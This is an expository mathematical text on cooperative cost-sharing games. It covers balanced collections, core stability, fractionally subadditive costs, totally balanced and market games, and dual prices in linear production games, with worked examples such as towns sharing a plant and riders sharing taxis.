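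Every other balanced collection is a weighted average of minimal ones. Take the coalitions 1, 12, 13 and 23 with weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Coalitions 1 and 23 form a minimal collection, so we can subtract 1/3 from the weight of each. This leaves the three pairs with 1/3 each, which is two-thirds of their usual weight of 1/2. The original collection therefore costs a third of 17 plus two-thirds of 15, or about 15.67. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so if any balanced collection costs less than c(N), some minimal one does too. In *On the Homotopy Type of Balanced subsets*, Bludov (2025) uses repeated subtraction like this to show that the possible weights form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the minimal collections.

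### The three towns' stable prices

The incremental test is the quickest way to find the core by hand. Town 1 must pay at least 14 − 11 = 3, town 2 at least 14 − 10 = 4 and town 3 at least 14 − 9 = 5. These minimums add up to 12, and the towns can divide the remaining 2 as they like. A town that pays the whole remainder is still charged less than its own plant would cost, so the core is a triangle with corners (5, 4, 5), (3, 6, 5) and (3, 4, 7).

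If the joint plant becomes more expensive, each town's minimum charge rises by the full increase. At a plant cost of 14.5, the minimum charges leave only 1 to divide. At 15 they leave nothing, so the only stable list is (4, 5, 6). At 15.5 the minimum charges are 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. They add up to 16.5, more than the plant costs, so the core is empty.

The costs are still subadditive at 15.5, because the cheapest way to divide the towns into separate groups costs 17. The most common error in applying the theorem is to test only partitions of N. Every partition passes when costs are subadditive, so this test can't show whether the core is empty. The three pairs at half weight fail the test because they cost 15, which is less than 15.5.

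We can use the same list of collections to answer more detailed questions about the core, such as whether a stable price list could charge town 1 the full 6 that it would pay alone. The other two towns would then pay the remaining 8 of the joint cost of 14. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, show that we can replace the cost of the remaining players by this amount and repeat the test. With c(23) = 8, the three pairs at half weight cost (9 + 10 + 8)/2 = 13.5, which is less than 14, so no stable price list can charge town 1 the full 6.

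### Four players

For four players, there are 41 minimal balanced collections besides the one containing only N. They fall into eight types. The examples below show one of each type, and relabelling the players gives the rest.

As a test case, suppose four people hire three-seat vans that cost 1 each. Player 1 travels with a cello and needs two seats. One van is enough for any one or two people, and for players 2, 3 and 4 together. Any other group of three needs two vans, and so do all four people.

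| Example | Weights | Number of this type | Cheapest for the vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 234 or 12, 34 | 1 each | 7 | 2 |
| 12, 3, 4 | 1 each | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 each | 1 | 4 |
| 123, 124, 34 | 1/2 each | 6 | 2 |
| 123, 124, 134, 234 | 1/3 each | 1 | 7/3 |
| 12, 13, 23, 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 4 | 5/2 |
| 12, 13, 14, 234 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 4 | 5/3 |
| 12, 13, 4, 234 | 1/2 each | 12 | 2 |

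Serving everyone costs 2, but the collection {12, 13, 14, 234} has a weighted cost of 5/3, with a weight of 1/3 on each pair and 2/3 on 234. These weights add up to 1 for every player, since player 1 is in all three pairs and each of the others is in one pair and in 234. The core is therefore empty, and the most that the four will pay is 5/3, for example with 2/3 from player 1 and 1/3 from each of the others. None of the other 40 collections costs less than 2, so a check that left this one out would wrongly conclude that the core is nonempty.

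We can compile such a table faster by replacing every coalition in a minimal collection with its complement, which gives another minimal collection. To find the new weights, we divide each old weight by the sum of the old weights minus 1. For example, the weights of {12, 13, 23, 4} add up to 5/2, so we divide them by 3/2. This gives the coalitions 34, 24, 14 and 123 with weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which is the type that fails for the vans.

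### Peleg's algorithm

In 1965 the mathematician Bezalel Peleg described how to build the minimal collections for n + 1 players from those for n. The new player p has to join coalitions whose weights add up to exactly 1, and there are four ways to arrange this:

1. Choose coalitions whose weights add up to 1, and add p to each of them.
2. Choose coalitions whose weights add up to less than 1, add p to each, and give the missing weight to p alone.
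3. Choose coalitions whose weights add up to less than 1 and add p to each. Then take another coalition T that has more than the missing weight, and split it into two. T with p gets the missing weight, and T without p keeps the rest.
4. Take two minimal collections that together leave only one degree of freedom in the weights, namely how much of each to use. Choose some of their coalitions for p to join, and set the proportions so that the weights of the chosen coalitions add up to 1.

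The minimal collections for two players are {12} and {1, 2}. To add player 3, the first method gives {123}, {13, 2} and {1, 23}, and the second gives {12, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. For the fourth method, we mix {12} and {1, 2} in equal parts, so that 12, 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1/2. Adding player 3 to 1 and to 2 then gives the three pairs, {12, 13, 23}. These six are all the minimal collections for three players.

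The fourth method also produces the collection that fails for the vans. We start with {1, 23} and the three pairs, and let player 4 join 1 and 23. Mixing {1, 23} and the pairs in proportions t and 1 − t gives 1 a weight of t and 23 a weight of t + (1 − t)/2. These two weights must add up to 1 because player 4 is only in those coalitions, so t = 1/3, which gives the earlier mixture of the coalitions 1, 12, 13 and 23. That mixture was not minimal on three players because t could vary. Adding player 4 fixes t, so the new collection has only one possible set of weights.

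The third method produces nothing new until there are five players. Starting from {12, 13, 14, 234}, player 5 can join 12 and 13, which gives player 5 a total weight of 2/3. The remaining 1/3 comes from splitting 234, which has weight 2/3, into 234 and 2345 with weight 1/3 each. The result is {125, 135, 14, 234, 2345}, where every coalition has weight 1/3.

Laplace Mermoud and colleagues proved that the four methods together generate every minimal collection, and wrote what they believe is the first computer implementation. Before their work, nobody knew the number of minimal collections for more than four players. Their counts include N alone:

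| Players | Minimal collections | Of which partitions | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 42 | 15 | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 1,292 | 52 | 1.05 seconds |
| 6 | 200,214 | 203 | 4 minutes |
| 7 | 132,422,036 | 877 | 63 hours |

With three players, testing only partitions misses one collection. With six, it misses 999 out of every thousand.

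### When to use the list

The minimal collections depend only on the number of players, so we can generate them once and use them for every game of that size. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues tested this on 5,000 random six-player games, all of which had a non-empty core, so the program had to check every inequality. The test took 0.96 seconds with the stored list, while solving a linear program for each game took 24.85 seconds.

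The comparison leaves out the four minutes needed to generate the list of collections. At these speeds, using the list saves time overall only after about 50,000 games. For a single game with six players, a linear program with 63 constraints is the better choice. It also produces a price list when the core is non-empty, whereas the list of collections shows only whether the core is empty.

Laplace Mermoud and colleagues claim that stored lists have an advantage up to seven players, but their timings are for six. The seven-player list is about 660 times longer, while the linear program grows only from 63 constraints to 127. If checking time grows in proportion to the list, a seven-player game with a non-empty core would take about 125 milliseconds. The linear programs for six players took 5 milliseconds each, so checking the list is probably slower for seven players unless most of the games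 fail a check early in the list.

The list is also useful when some costs are still unknown. The towns' table shows that stable prices exist for any joint cost up to 15, and we can see at once how that limit changes if a pair finds a cheaper site. With linear programming, we would have to solve a new problem for each new set of costs.

### The shape of the set of games with a core

A cost function for three players is a list of seven numbers, or a point in seven-dimensional space. In 2025, *On the Set of Balanced Games* fully described the region where the core is non-empty. Its results are for profits, but reversing the inequalities translates them into costs.

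The cost functions that have stable prices form a cone. If two cost functions have stable prices, adding those prices gives stable prices for their sum, and if we double all the costs, doubling the prices keeps them stable. The cone has one flat side for each minimal balanced collection other than N alone, which makes 5 sides for three players, 41 for four and 1,291 for five. Every inequality is therefore necessary, because for each one some cost function violates it and satisfies all the others. The cost function in the van example violates only the inequality for {12, 13, 14, 234}.

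A cost function's position in the cone determines the dimension of its core. Inside the cone, every minimal collection costs more than c(N), and the core has the largest possible dimension, as with the towns' triangle. On a side of the cone whose collection contains n coalitions, the core is a single price list. The towns' cost function lies on such a side when the joint plant costs 15, because the three pairs at half weight also cost 15.

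A balanced collection with fewer coalitions usually leaves some freedom in how the towns divide the cost. If the joint cost stays at 14 but town 1 could supply itself for 3, the collection {1, 23} also costs exactly 14. Town 1 then has to pay 3, and the core shrinks to the edge of the triangle between (3, 6, 5) and (3, 4, 7).

Where several sides meet, the core is a single point exactly when the coalitions in their collections determine every price. Suppose there are four players and the collections {12, 34} and {1, 234} both cost exactly c(N). Each of these coalitions pays its full cost, which determines y₁, y₂ and the sum y₃ + y₄, but not how players 3 and 4 share that sum. If the second collection is {13, 124, 234} instead, then y₄ = c(124) − c(12), and the other prices follow.

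The paper also considers non-negative profits with the total fixed at 1, which makes the region bounded. At each corner of the region, every coalition makes either 0 or 1, and all the smaller coalitions that make 1 share at least one member, so giving the whole profit to that member is stable. There are 19 such corners for three players, 471 for four and 162,631 for five, and every other game in the region is a weighted average of them. The shape becomes much more complicated if the profits must also be monotone. It then has 9,002 corners for four players, most of which include fractional profits, and the paper gives no general description of them.

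## Requiring stable prices for every coalition: fractionally subadditive costs

Four taxi riders have stable prices of 1/2 each. If one of them cancels, the other three still need two taxis and have no stable prices. A provider who doesn't know in advance who will turn up may therefore want stable prices for every coalition, which is a much stronger requirement than a nonempty core for N.

Authors sometimes treat the two requirements as the same. *On the Complexity of Trial and Error* (2012) presents the Bondareva-Shapley theorem as the claim that the core is non-empty exactly when the cost function is fractionally subadditive, and concludes that a method for finding core prices can also test for fractional subadditivity. The four taxi riders' costs would pass that test, but they aren't fractionally subadditive, because any three of the riders cost 2 together while their three pairs, each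 weighted 1/2, cover them for 3/2. A non-empty core for N puts an upper limit on c(N) but not on the costs of smaller coalitions. Feige avoids the mistake by defining the condition "with respect to" the full set of players, and Bangachev and Weinberg (2023), in *q-Partitioning Valuations*, state one theorem for N and another for every coalition.

A subgame keeps only the players in a coalition S and the costs of groups within S. Shapley and Shubik call a game totally balanced if the game and all its subgames have a core. They give a four-player profit game that has a core but isn't totally balanced. Any two of players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1 together, any three players earn 1, and all four earn 2. Single players and pairs that include player 4 earn nothing. Payoffs of 1/2 each are in the core. The subgame without player 4 has no core, because each of the three pairs would have to receive at least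 1 from a total of 1. These profits are the same as the four taxi riders' savings, except that player 4 saves nothing by sharing with just one other rider.

### The equivalence theorem

A fractional cover of S assigns non-negative weights to sets of players so that, for each member of S, the weights of the sets containing that member add up to at least 1. The sets may include players outside S. A cost function c is fractionally subadditive if, for every coalition S, c(S) is at most the total weighted cost of every fractional cover of S.

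For a monotone cost function c, these conditions are equivalent: (1) every coalition has stable non-negative prices, (2) c is fractionally subadditive, and (3) c is a maximum of non-negative additive functions.

Auction theorists call functions of the last kind XOS. For example, suppose a firm rents desks at 1 each for two morning workers and two evening workers, who can use the same desks. A group needs as many desks as it has people in its larger shift. One additive function counts the morning workers, another counts the evening workers, and the cost is the larger count. Any maximum of non-negative additive functions can be read similarly, as the cost of enough capacity for the busiest period, where each function adds up the members' demands in one period. So monotone costs allow stable prices in every group exactly when they have the same form as the cost of meeting peak demand.

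Feige proves that fractional subadditivity and the maximum form are equivalent. Suppose first that c is a maximum of non-negative additive functions. Take any fractional cover of S with weights α(T), and let a be the additive function that gives the maximum at S. Then

c(S) = a(S) ≤ Σ α(T) a(T) ≤ Σ α(T) c(T).

The first inequality holds because the weighted sum counts every member of S at least once and no player's amount is negative. The second holds because a never exceeds c.

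For the converse, suppose c is fractionally subadditive. Fix a coalition S and look for its cheapest fractional cover:

- minimise Σ x(T) c(T),
- subject to the weights of the sets containing j adding up to at least 1, for every j in S,
- and x(T) ≥ 0 for every set T.

No cover costs less than c(S), and S with a weight of 1 costs exactly c(S), so the minimum is c(S). The dual program has one price for each member of S:

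- maximise y(S),
- subject to y(T ∩ S) ≤ c(T) for every set T,
- and yⱼ ≥ 0 for every j in S.

By strong duality, the dual program's maximum is also c(S). We take prices that reach this maximum and assign zero to everyone outside S. This gives a non-negative additive function a_S that equals c(S) at S and never exceeds c at any other coalition. We construct such a function for every coalition. At any coalition T, none of these functions exceeds c(T), and a_T equals it, so their maximum is c.

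The same dual prices are stable for S, because they collect c(S) and charge no group within S more than its cost. Fractional subadditivity therefore gives every coalition stable non-negative prices. To prove the reverse, suppose y is a list of stable non-negative prices for S, and take any fractional cover of S. Then

c(S) = y(S) ≤ Σ α(T) y(T ∩ S) ≤ Σ α(T) c(T ∩ S) ≤ Σ α(T) c(T).

The middle inequality follows from stability, since T ∩ S lies inside S. The last one follows from monotonicity, which the proof needs only for this step.

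Part of this theorem is older than Bondareva's paper. Lorentz (1952), in *Multiply Subadditive Functions*, proved that a function is a supremum of non-negative additive functions exactly when it is increasing and "multiply subadditive". A function c is multiply subadditive if p·c(S) is at most the total cost of any list of sets that covers S exactly p times. The taxi costs fail this condition because the three pairs cover the three riders twice, and 2 × 2 is more than 3. Lorentz was studying spaces of functions, and his proof uses the Hahn-Banach theorem, a general result about extending linear functions, where Feige uses linear programming.

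### Covers that reach outside the coalition

A group that defects from S contains only members of S, but a fractional cover of S can use sets that include other players. This difference matters when costs aren't monotone. Suppose c(1) = c(2) = 1 and c(12) = 1/2. A player alone pays 1, and two players together can pay 1/4 each, so every coalition has stable non-negative prices. But c is not a maximum of non-negative additive functions, because a function that assigns 1 to player 1 assigns at least 1 to the pair, which costs only 1/2. The cover inequality for player 1 also fails, since the set 12 covers player 1 for 1/2. When player 1 is the only customer, the pair can't form. If player 1 could buy the service for two and waste half of it, the cost of serving player 1 would fall to 1/2.

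With monotone costs, we can replace every set T in a cover of S by T ∩ S without raising the total, so allowing sets with members outside S never gives a cheaper cover. Without that assumption, allowing such sets makes every fractionally subadditive function monotone, because any set T that contains S covers S with a weight of 1, which gives c(S) ≤ c(T).

Babaioff and Feige (2019), in *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*, call a fractional cover of S proper if all its sets lie inside S. For non-negative costs, the inequalities for proper covers hold exactly when every coalition has stable non-negative prices. If prices may be negative, the test for S uses balanced collections of subsets of S instead.

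Each version corresponds to a different kind of maximum. To turn a price list for S into an additive function that never exceeds c, we must also assign amounts to the players outside S. Zero may be too high, but a sufficiently negative amount always works. In the two-player example, c is the maximum of the additive functions (1, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1), whose entries are the amounts for players 1 and 2.

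| Requirement for every coalition S | Sets in the test for S | Total weight for each member | c is a maximum of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable prices of either sign | Inside S | Exactly 1 | Additive functions of either sign |
| Stable non-negative prices | Inside S | At least 1 | Additive functions, including one that equals c(S) at S and is non-negative for members of S |
| Non-negative prices that collect c(S), with y(T ∩ S) ≤ c(T) for every set T | Any | At least 1 | Non-negative additive functions |

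The requirements get stricter down the table. The three-player example in which player 2 had to receive a payment meets only the requirement that allows negative prices. The two-player example also meets the requirement of non-negative prices, but fails the one that lets covers use larger sets. For monotone costs, all three requirements are equivalent because stable prices are never negative. A monotone cost function is therefore fractionally subadditive exactly when its game is totally balanced.

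### The towns' costs as a maximum

The three towns have stable prices for their joint plant. Each pair also has stable prices, since sharing a plant costs less than building two. The theorem therefore guarantees that their costs are a maximum of non-negative additive functions. Feige's proof would produce seven functions, one for each coalition, but four are enough:

| Amounts for towns 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
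|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 4 | **6** | 3 | 4 | **9** | **10** | 7 | 13 |
| 2, 7, 4 | 2 | **7** | 4 | **9** | 6 | **11** | 13 |
| 2, 3, 8 | 2 | 3 | **8** | 5 | **10** | **11** | 13 |
| 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | **9** | 9 | 10 | **14** |
| Maximum = cost | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

At least four functions are needed. A function that assigns 6 to town 1 and 7 to town 2 would assign 13 to the pair, which costs only 9. The same problem arises for the other two pairs, so each town needs its own function to reach its stand-alone cost. None of these three functions can also reach 14 for all three towns, because every town pays less than its stand-alone cost under stable prices for the joint plant.

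Only the function with amounts 4, 5 and 5 is a stable price list for all three towns, because the amounts in the others add up to only 13, which wouldn't pay for the plant. Kroupa and Studený (2018) discuss a stronger property, called exactness, in *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games*. A cost function is exact if, for every coalition S, some stable price list for N charges S exactly c(S). The towns' costs aren't exact, since town 1 pays at most 5 under any stable price list.

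To test a three-player game for total balancedness, we check one inequality for each of the three pairs and five for all three players. One of these eight is redundant, because c(12) ≤ c(1) + c(2) and c(123) ≤ c(12) + c(3) together imply c(123) ≤ c(1) + c(2) + c(3). With four players, there are 6 inequalities for pairs, 20 for groups of three and 41 for all four players, which makes 67 in all, including redundant ones. For any number of players, Kroupa and Studený show that the necessary inequalities correspond to the minimal balanced collections they call irreducible.

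### Minimum games, flow games and market games

Kalai and Zemel (1982), in *Totally Balanced Games and Games of Flow*, proved the profit version of the theorem, that a profit game is totally balanced exactly when it is the minimum of finitely many additive games. As with costs, we can prove this by giving the members of each coalition S core payoffs and giving every outsider an amount so large that any group containing an outsider receives at least its profit.

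With profits, these amounts are non-negative without a separate monotonicity assumption. If no coalition makes a loss, members receive at least what they could earn alone, and the outsiders' amounts are large and positive. With costs, the outsiders' amounts have to be low, and monotonicity ensures that zero is low enough.

Kalai and Zemel use the minimum form to connect total balancedness with networks. In a flow game, players own arcs, such as pipes, each with a limited capacity. A coalition's value is the largest flow it can send from a source to a destination through its own arcs. A cut is a set of arcs whose removal disconnects the source from the destination. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, a coalition's value equals the smallest total capacity that its members own in any cut of the whole network. For each cut, the capacity a coalition owns is the sum of what its members own, so the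 value is a minimum of additive functions.

Conversely, any minimum of non-negative additive functions comes from a flow network with a chain of stages between the source and the destination. Each function becomes one stage of parallel pipes, one per player, with each pipe's capacity equal to that player's amount. A coalition S can send at most a₁(S) through the first stage, a₂(S) through the second, and so on, so its largest flow is the smallest of these numbers. The narrowest stage therefore determines a coalition's profit, just as the busiest period determines its cost when costs are fractionally subadditive.

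In this construction each player owns a pipe in every stage. Xiao, Zhang and Fang (2026) note in *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games* that flow games coincide with non-negative totally balanced games when players may own several arcs, and they study the special case where each player owns one. They also cite a result that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a given division lies in the core of a flow game. So even when every coalition has a stable division, no fast method is known for checking a proposed one in general.

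Shapley and Shubik show that the totally balanced games are exactly the market games. Every market game is totally balanced because market games always have a nonempty core and any group of traders forms a smaller market. To prove the converse, they construct a market from any profit game v. Each trader owns one unit of their own time, and a coalition T earns v(T) per unit of time that all its members spend working together. The value of a bundle of times is the most money the traders can earn by dividing those times among coalitions. This value is concave because averaging the divisions of two bundles gives a feasible division of the average bundle.

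In this market, the members of S earn

v̂(S) = the maximum of Σ λ(T) v(T) over all balanced collections of S.

Shapley and Shubik call v̂ the cover of the game, a different use of the word from a fractional cover of a set. A game has a nonempty core exactly when v̂(N) = v(N), and a totally balanced game equals its own cover. The market therefore reproduces every totally balanced game, which proves that market games and totally balanced games are the same class.

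A game that isn't totally balanced changes when we turn it into a market. Three taxi riders save 1 together, but in the constructed market each pair operates for half the time, so the three earn 3/2. In Shapley and Shubik's four-player game, the cover likewise raises the profit of players 1, 2 and 3 from 1 to 3/2. The core stays the same because stable payoffs already give each pair of these players at least 1, and so give the three at least 3/2 in total. Shapley and Shubik prove that taking the cover never changes a nonempty core.

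### The largest fractionally subadditive function below a cost function

We can do the same for costs by lowering them instead of raising profits. For a non-negative cost function c, let ĉ(S) be the smallest weighted cost of any fractional cover of S. By duality,

ĉ(S) = the maximum of y(S) over non-negative prices with y(T ∩ S) ≤ c(T) for every set T.

Since S covers itself, ĉ never exceeds c. It is fractionally subadditive because the prices that solve the maximisation for each coalition, with zeros for outsiders, make it a maximum of non-negative additive functions. No larger function below c is fractionally subadditive. If g is fractionally subadditive and never exceeds c, then for any fractional cover of S

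g(S) ≤ Σ α(T) g(T) ≤ Σ α(T) c(T),

and the cheapest cover gives g(S) ≤ ĉ(S).

For monotone costs, ĉ(S) is the most that the members of S can pay in total at non-negative prices without any group among them paying more than its own cost. The difference c(S) − ĉ(S) is the subsidy they would need, and it is zero exactly when S has stable prices. For taxis, ĉ is 1 for a single rider and |S|/2 for any larger group. Every group with an odd number of riders, from three up, needs a subsidy of 1/2, the cost of the empty seat. If the towns' joint plant costs 15.5, ĉ lowers that cost to 15 and leaves the others unchanged.

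### Submodular, fractionally subadditive and subadditive costs

Every monotone submodular cost function is fractionally subadditive, and every fractionally subadditive one is subadditive. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, prove the first implication by putting the players in order and charging each the extra cost of joining those ahead. Each order gives an additive function that never exceeds c, and its amounts are non-negative because c is monotone. If the members of S come first in the order, the function equals c(S) at S. So c is the maximum of these functions over all orders.

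Subadditivity follows from fractional subadditivity because S and T, with a weight of 1 each, cover S ∪ T.

Feige's three-item example, in which every single player and every pair costs 1, shows that neither implication reverses, because the cost of serving all three players has a different upper limit in each class:

- Submodular: 1. Adding player 3 to player 1 costs nothing, so adding player 3 to players 1 and 2 costs nothing either.
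- Fractionally subadditive: 3/2. The three pairs with a weight of 1/2 each cover everyone for 3/2. At that limit, c is the maximum of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).
- Subadditive: 2. A pair and the remaining player cost 1 each, and taxi costs reach this limit.

Feige also gives a family of subadditive functions that are not always fractionally subadditive. In this family, the cost of S is the smallest number of sets from a fixed list that together contain S. Taxi costs are an example, where the list consists of the pairs of riders.

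Bangachev and Weinberg define a chain of classes between subadditive and fractionally subadditive functions. They divide the members of a coalition into q groups, some of which may be empty, and treat each group as one player. A monotone cost function is q-partitioning if, for every coalition and every such division, there are stable non-negative prices for the groups. This is equivalent to subadditivity when q is two, because prices for two groups are unstable only if one group pays more than its own cost, and to fractional subadditivity when q equals the number of players. Subadditivity therefore guarantees stable prices when the players form two groups, but not always when they form three.

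If every coalition smaller than N costs 1, the limit on c(N) in each class is q/(q − 1). Leaving out each city in turn gives q groups, and each city is in q − 1 of them, so a weight of 1/(q − 1) on each group covers everyone. For three players, the limit is 2 with two cities and 3/2 with three, as in Feige's example. For ten players, it falls from 2 with two cities to 10/9 with ten.

A monotone cost function that depends only on the number of players is fractionally subadditive exactly when the average cost per player never rises as the group grows, so we can tell the classes apart without searching for covers. If the average never rises, charging everyone in S the average cost of S is stable. Conversely, suppose S has stable prices. Across all groups of t players within S, the average payment is t times the average price in S, so at least one group pays at least that much. By stability,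 the average price in S is therefore no higher than the average cost per player in a group of t. Lorentz proved a continuous version of this rule, in which cost depends on the size of a region that can be divided into pieces of any smaller size.

| Cost of 1, 2 and 3 players | Extra cost of each player | Average cost | Strictest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | Submodular |
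| 2, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | Fractionally subadditive |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 2/3 | Subadditive |
| 2, 3, 5 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 3/2, 5/3 | Subadditive |

Lehmann and colleagues use the examples 2, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 5 to separate the classes for buyers' valuations. They rule out 2, 3, 5 directly from the maximum form. Some additive function would have to assign the three players a total of 5, so its two largest amounts would total at least 10/3, but every pair costs only 3.

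Babaioff and Feige need a result for submodular functions that aren't monotone. In their setting, a group chooses an alternative, such as which student gets which room, and members compensate each other with money. For each set of people, they take the most welfare that any alternative would give the set and subtract the set's expected welfare under a reference lottery. The difference is non-negative, but adding a person can lower it, so they can't use the equivalence for monotone functions. They want non-negative shares so that nobody does worse than under the lottery. The ordering method doesn't guarantee this. In the two-player example, which is submodular, it gives 1 and −1/2.

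They prove that every non-negative submodular function nevertheless satisfies the inequalities for proper covers. Suppose some proper cover of S cost less than c(S). We can scale down the weights until some player j has a total weight of exactly 1. Because costs are non-negative, the cover still costs less than c(S). We then remove j from S and from every set in the cover. By submodularity, the cost of the cover falls by at least as much as the cost of S, so the reduced cover still costs less than the reduced coalition. Repeating this removes every player and leaves a cover that costs less than c(∅) = 0, which is impossible. So every coalition has stable non-negative prices, such as 1/4 each for the pair in the two-player example.

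Submodular costs also let a provider coordinate the price lists for different coalitions. If the ordering method uses the same order of players for every coalition, nobody's price rises when someone else joins. Xiao and colleagues call the profit version of such a system a population monotonic allocation scheme. Any game with such a scheme has a nonempty core in every subgame, but the converse is false.

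In the shared-desk example, every group of workers has stable prices, but in some groups a newcomer will raise the price that someone else pays. One evening worker and both morning workers need two desks. Because the evening worker could share a single desk with either morning worker, each morning worker has to pay 1 and the evening worker pays nothing. Likewise, with one morning worker and both evening workers, each evening worker pays 1 and the morning worker pays nothing. If no price may rise when a colleague joins, one morning worker and one evening worker sharing a desk must already pay at least 1 each, but their desk costs only 1 in total.

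## Finding prices when there are too many coalitions to list

Thirty players can form 1,073,741,823 coalitions, too many to list a cost for each or to solve a linear program with one constraint per coalition. Costs usually come from a much shorter description, such as a map of a network or a list of machines, and the fast methods for finding stable prices use that description. Vazirani (2023), in *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games*, writes that the Bondareva-Shapley theorem "had no useful algorithmic consequences", because its linear program has exponentially many variables and ignores the problem's structure. Most of the methods that work apply the same duality argument to a smaller program.

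### Charging players in a fixed order

When costs are submodular, the provider doesn't need a linear program. It can put the players in any order and charge each the extra cost of adding them to those ahead, as with the group ticket, and the prices will always be stable. For thirty players, this takes thirty cost calculations instead of about a billion.

Suppose three airlines share a runway and need lengths that cost 2, 5 and 9. A runway long enough for one airline also serves any that needs less, so a coalition's cost is the highest of its members' costs, which is submodular. Taking the airlines in this order gives prices of 2, 3 and 4, while in the reverse order the third airline pays 9 and the others pay nothing. The average over all six orders is called the Shapley value. Here it is 2/3, 13/6 and 37/6, which divides the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the airlines that need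 it. Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that, for the equivalent class of profit games, the Shapley value is the centre of gravity of the core's corners.

If costs aren't submodular, the method can fail even when stable prices exist. It charges the four taxi riders 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the first and third riders pay 2 in total, although a ride for just the two of them would cost 1.

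### Dual prices as charges

A factory, a hospital and a school need electricity and heat. A combined plant produces one unit of each for 3, the grid supplies a unit of electricity for 2, and a boiler supplies a unit of heat for 2. The users can buy any fraction of a unit.

| User | Electricity | Heat | Cost alone | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Hospital | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
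| School | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 6 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

Together they run the combined plant for four units and buy two units from the grid, at a total cost of 16. One more unit of electricity would come from the grid and cost 2. One more unit of heat would cost only 1, because running the plant for another unit costs 3 but saves 2 on grid electricity. In the last column, each user pays 2 per unit of electricity and 1 per unit of heat.

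We can show that these charges are stable without checking any coalition. At these unit prices, the output of the combined plant is worth 3, a unit from the grid is worth 2 and a unit from the boiler is worth 1, so no process yields output worth more than the process costs to run. A coalition must therefore spend at least what its needs are worth, however it meets them.

Owen (1975), in *On the core of linear production games*, proved the general result in profit form. For costs, let dᵢ be the list of amounts that player i needs, and d(S) the total for a coalition. The coalition chooses how much to use each process, x, at unit costs p:

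- minimise p·x,
- subject to Ax ≥ d(S) and x ≥ 0,

where the matrix A records how much of each good a unit of each process yields. The dual program looks for unit prices u for the goods:

- maximise u·d(S),
- subject to uA ≤ p and u ≥ 0.

Let u be an optimal dual solution for N, and charge player i the amount u·dᵢ. By strong duality, the charges add up to c(N). Because the coalition appears only in the dual's objective, u also satisfies the dual constraints for every smaller coalition S, so y(S) = u·d(S) ≤ c(S) by weak duality. One linear program, whose size depends on the numbers of goods and processes, replaces the 2ⁿ − 1 constraints. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) attributes the result's broad practical impact to this calculation, since balancedness alone would show only that stable payoffs exist.

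The argument requires that each coalition's needs are the sum of its members' needs, that every coalition can use the same processes at the same unit costs, and that the problem for N has an optimal solution. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (2026) checks the corresponding conditions for a group that invests jointly in capacity. Each member's payoff is the sum, over all periods, of its demand times that period's dual price.

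Dual prices don't always give the whole core. The school must pay 3, and the factory and hospital split the remaining 13, with the factory paying anything from 8 to 9. Charging the factory 8.5, the hospital 4.5 and the school 3 is stable, but no unit prices for electricity and heat produce these charges. If there are two of each user, only one set of charges is stable. The six users need 12 units of electricity and 8 of heat, which cost 32. Without one factory, the other five would pay 23, so each factory must pay at least 9. It can't be charged more, because it would pay 9 alone. Similar calculations force each school to pay 3 and each hospital 4. The cases differ because electricity stays the scarcer good in the combined plant's output whoever leaves when there are two of each user, whereas with only one of each, removing the factory makes heat scarcer and changes the marginal prices.

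Owen proved that the core shrinks towards the competitive prices as each player is replicated. In the non-degenerate case, the core reaches them after finitely many copies, as it does here, but in degenerate cases it may only approach them.

In some games, every core price list comes from the dual even without replication. This happens when each player needs one unit of a separate good and each process serves a fixed group of players once. That group is a coalition, so its stability condition is the same as the dual constraint for the process. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* credits this case to Samet and Zemel (1984). Vazirani finds a similar difference in matching games, such as one where a tennis club enters mixed doubles teams in several tournaments and divides the winnings. If every player can enter the same number of tournaments, the dual solutions give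 the whole core. If the limits differ between players, they may give only part of it.

Dual prices can also leave an essential player with nothing. Suppose one player owns a left glove, another owns two right gloves, and a pair sells for 1. Because one right glove is spare, right gloves have a dual price of 0, and their owner gets nothing even though no pair can be sold without that player. An equal split is also in the core here, but *Avoiding unfairness of Owen allocations in linear production processes* (2012) shows that choosing a different core allocation does not always avoid the problem.

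### When services come in whole units

Taxis come in whole numbers, so the actual cost for three riders is 2. Dual prices recover only 3/2, which is what the riders would pay to share one and a half taxis if fractions were possible.

In a covering game, the provider has a list of sets A₁, …, Aₘ, and set Aⱼ costs dⱼ. The cost c(S) is that of the cheapest selection of whole sets that together contain S. For taxis, the sets are the pairs of riders. If the provider could buy fractions of sets, the problem for N would be a linear program, called the linear relaxation:

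- minimise Σ dⱼxⱼ,
- subject to the amounts xⱼ of the sets containing player i adding up to at least 1, for every player i,
- and xⱼ ≥ 0 for every set.

Its dual is

- maximise y(N),
- subject to y(Aⱼ) ≤ dⱼ for every listed set,
- and yᵢ ≥ 0 for every player.

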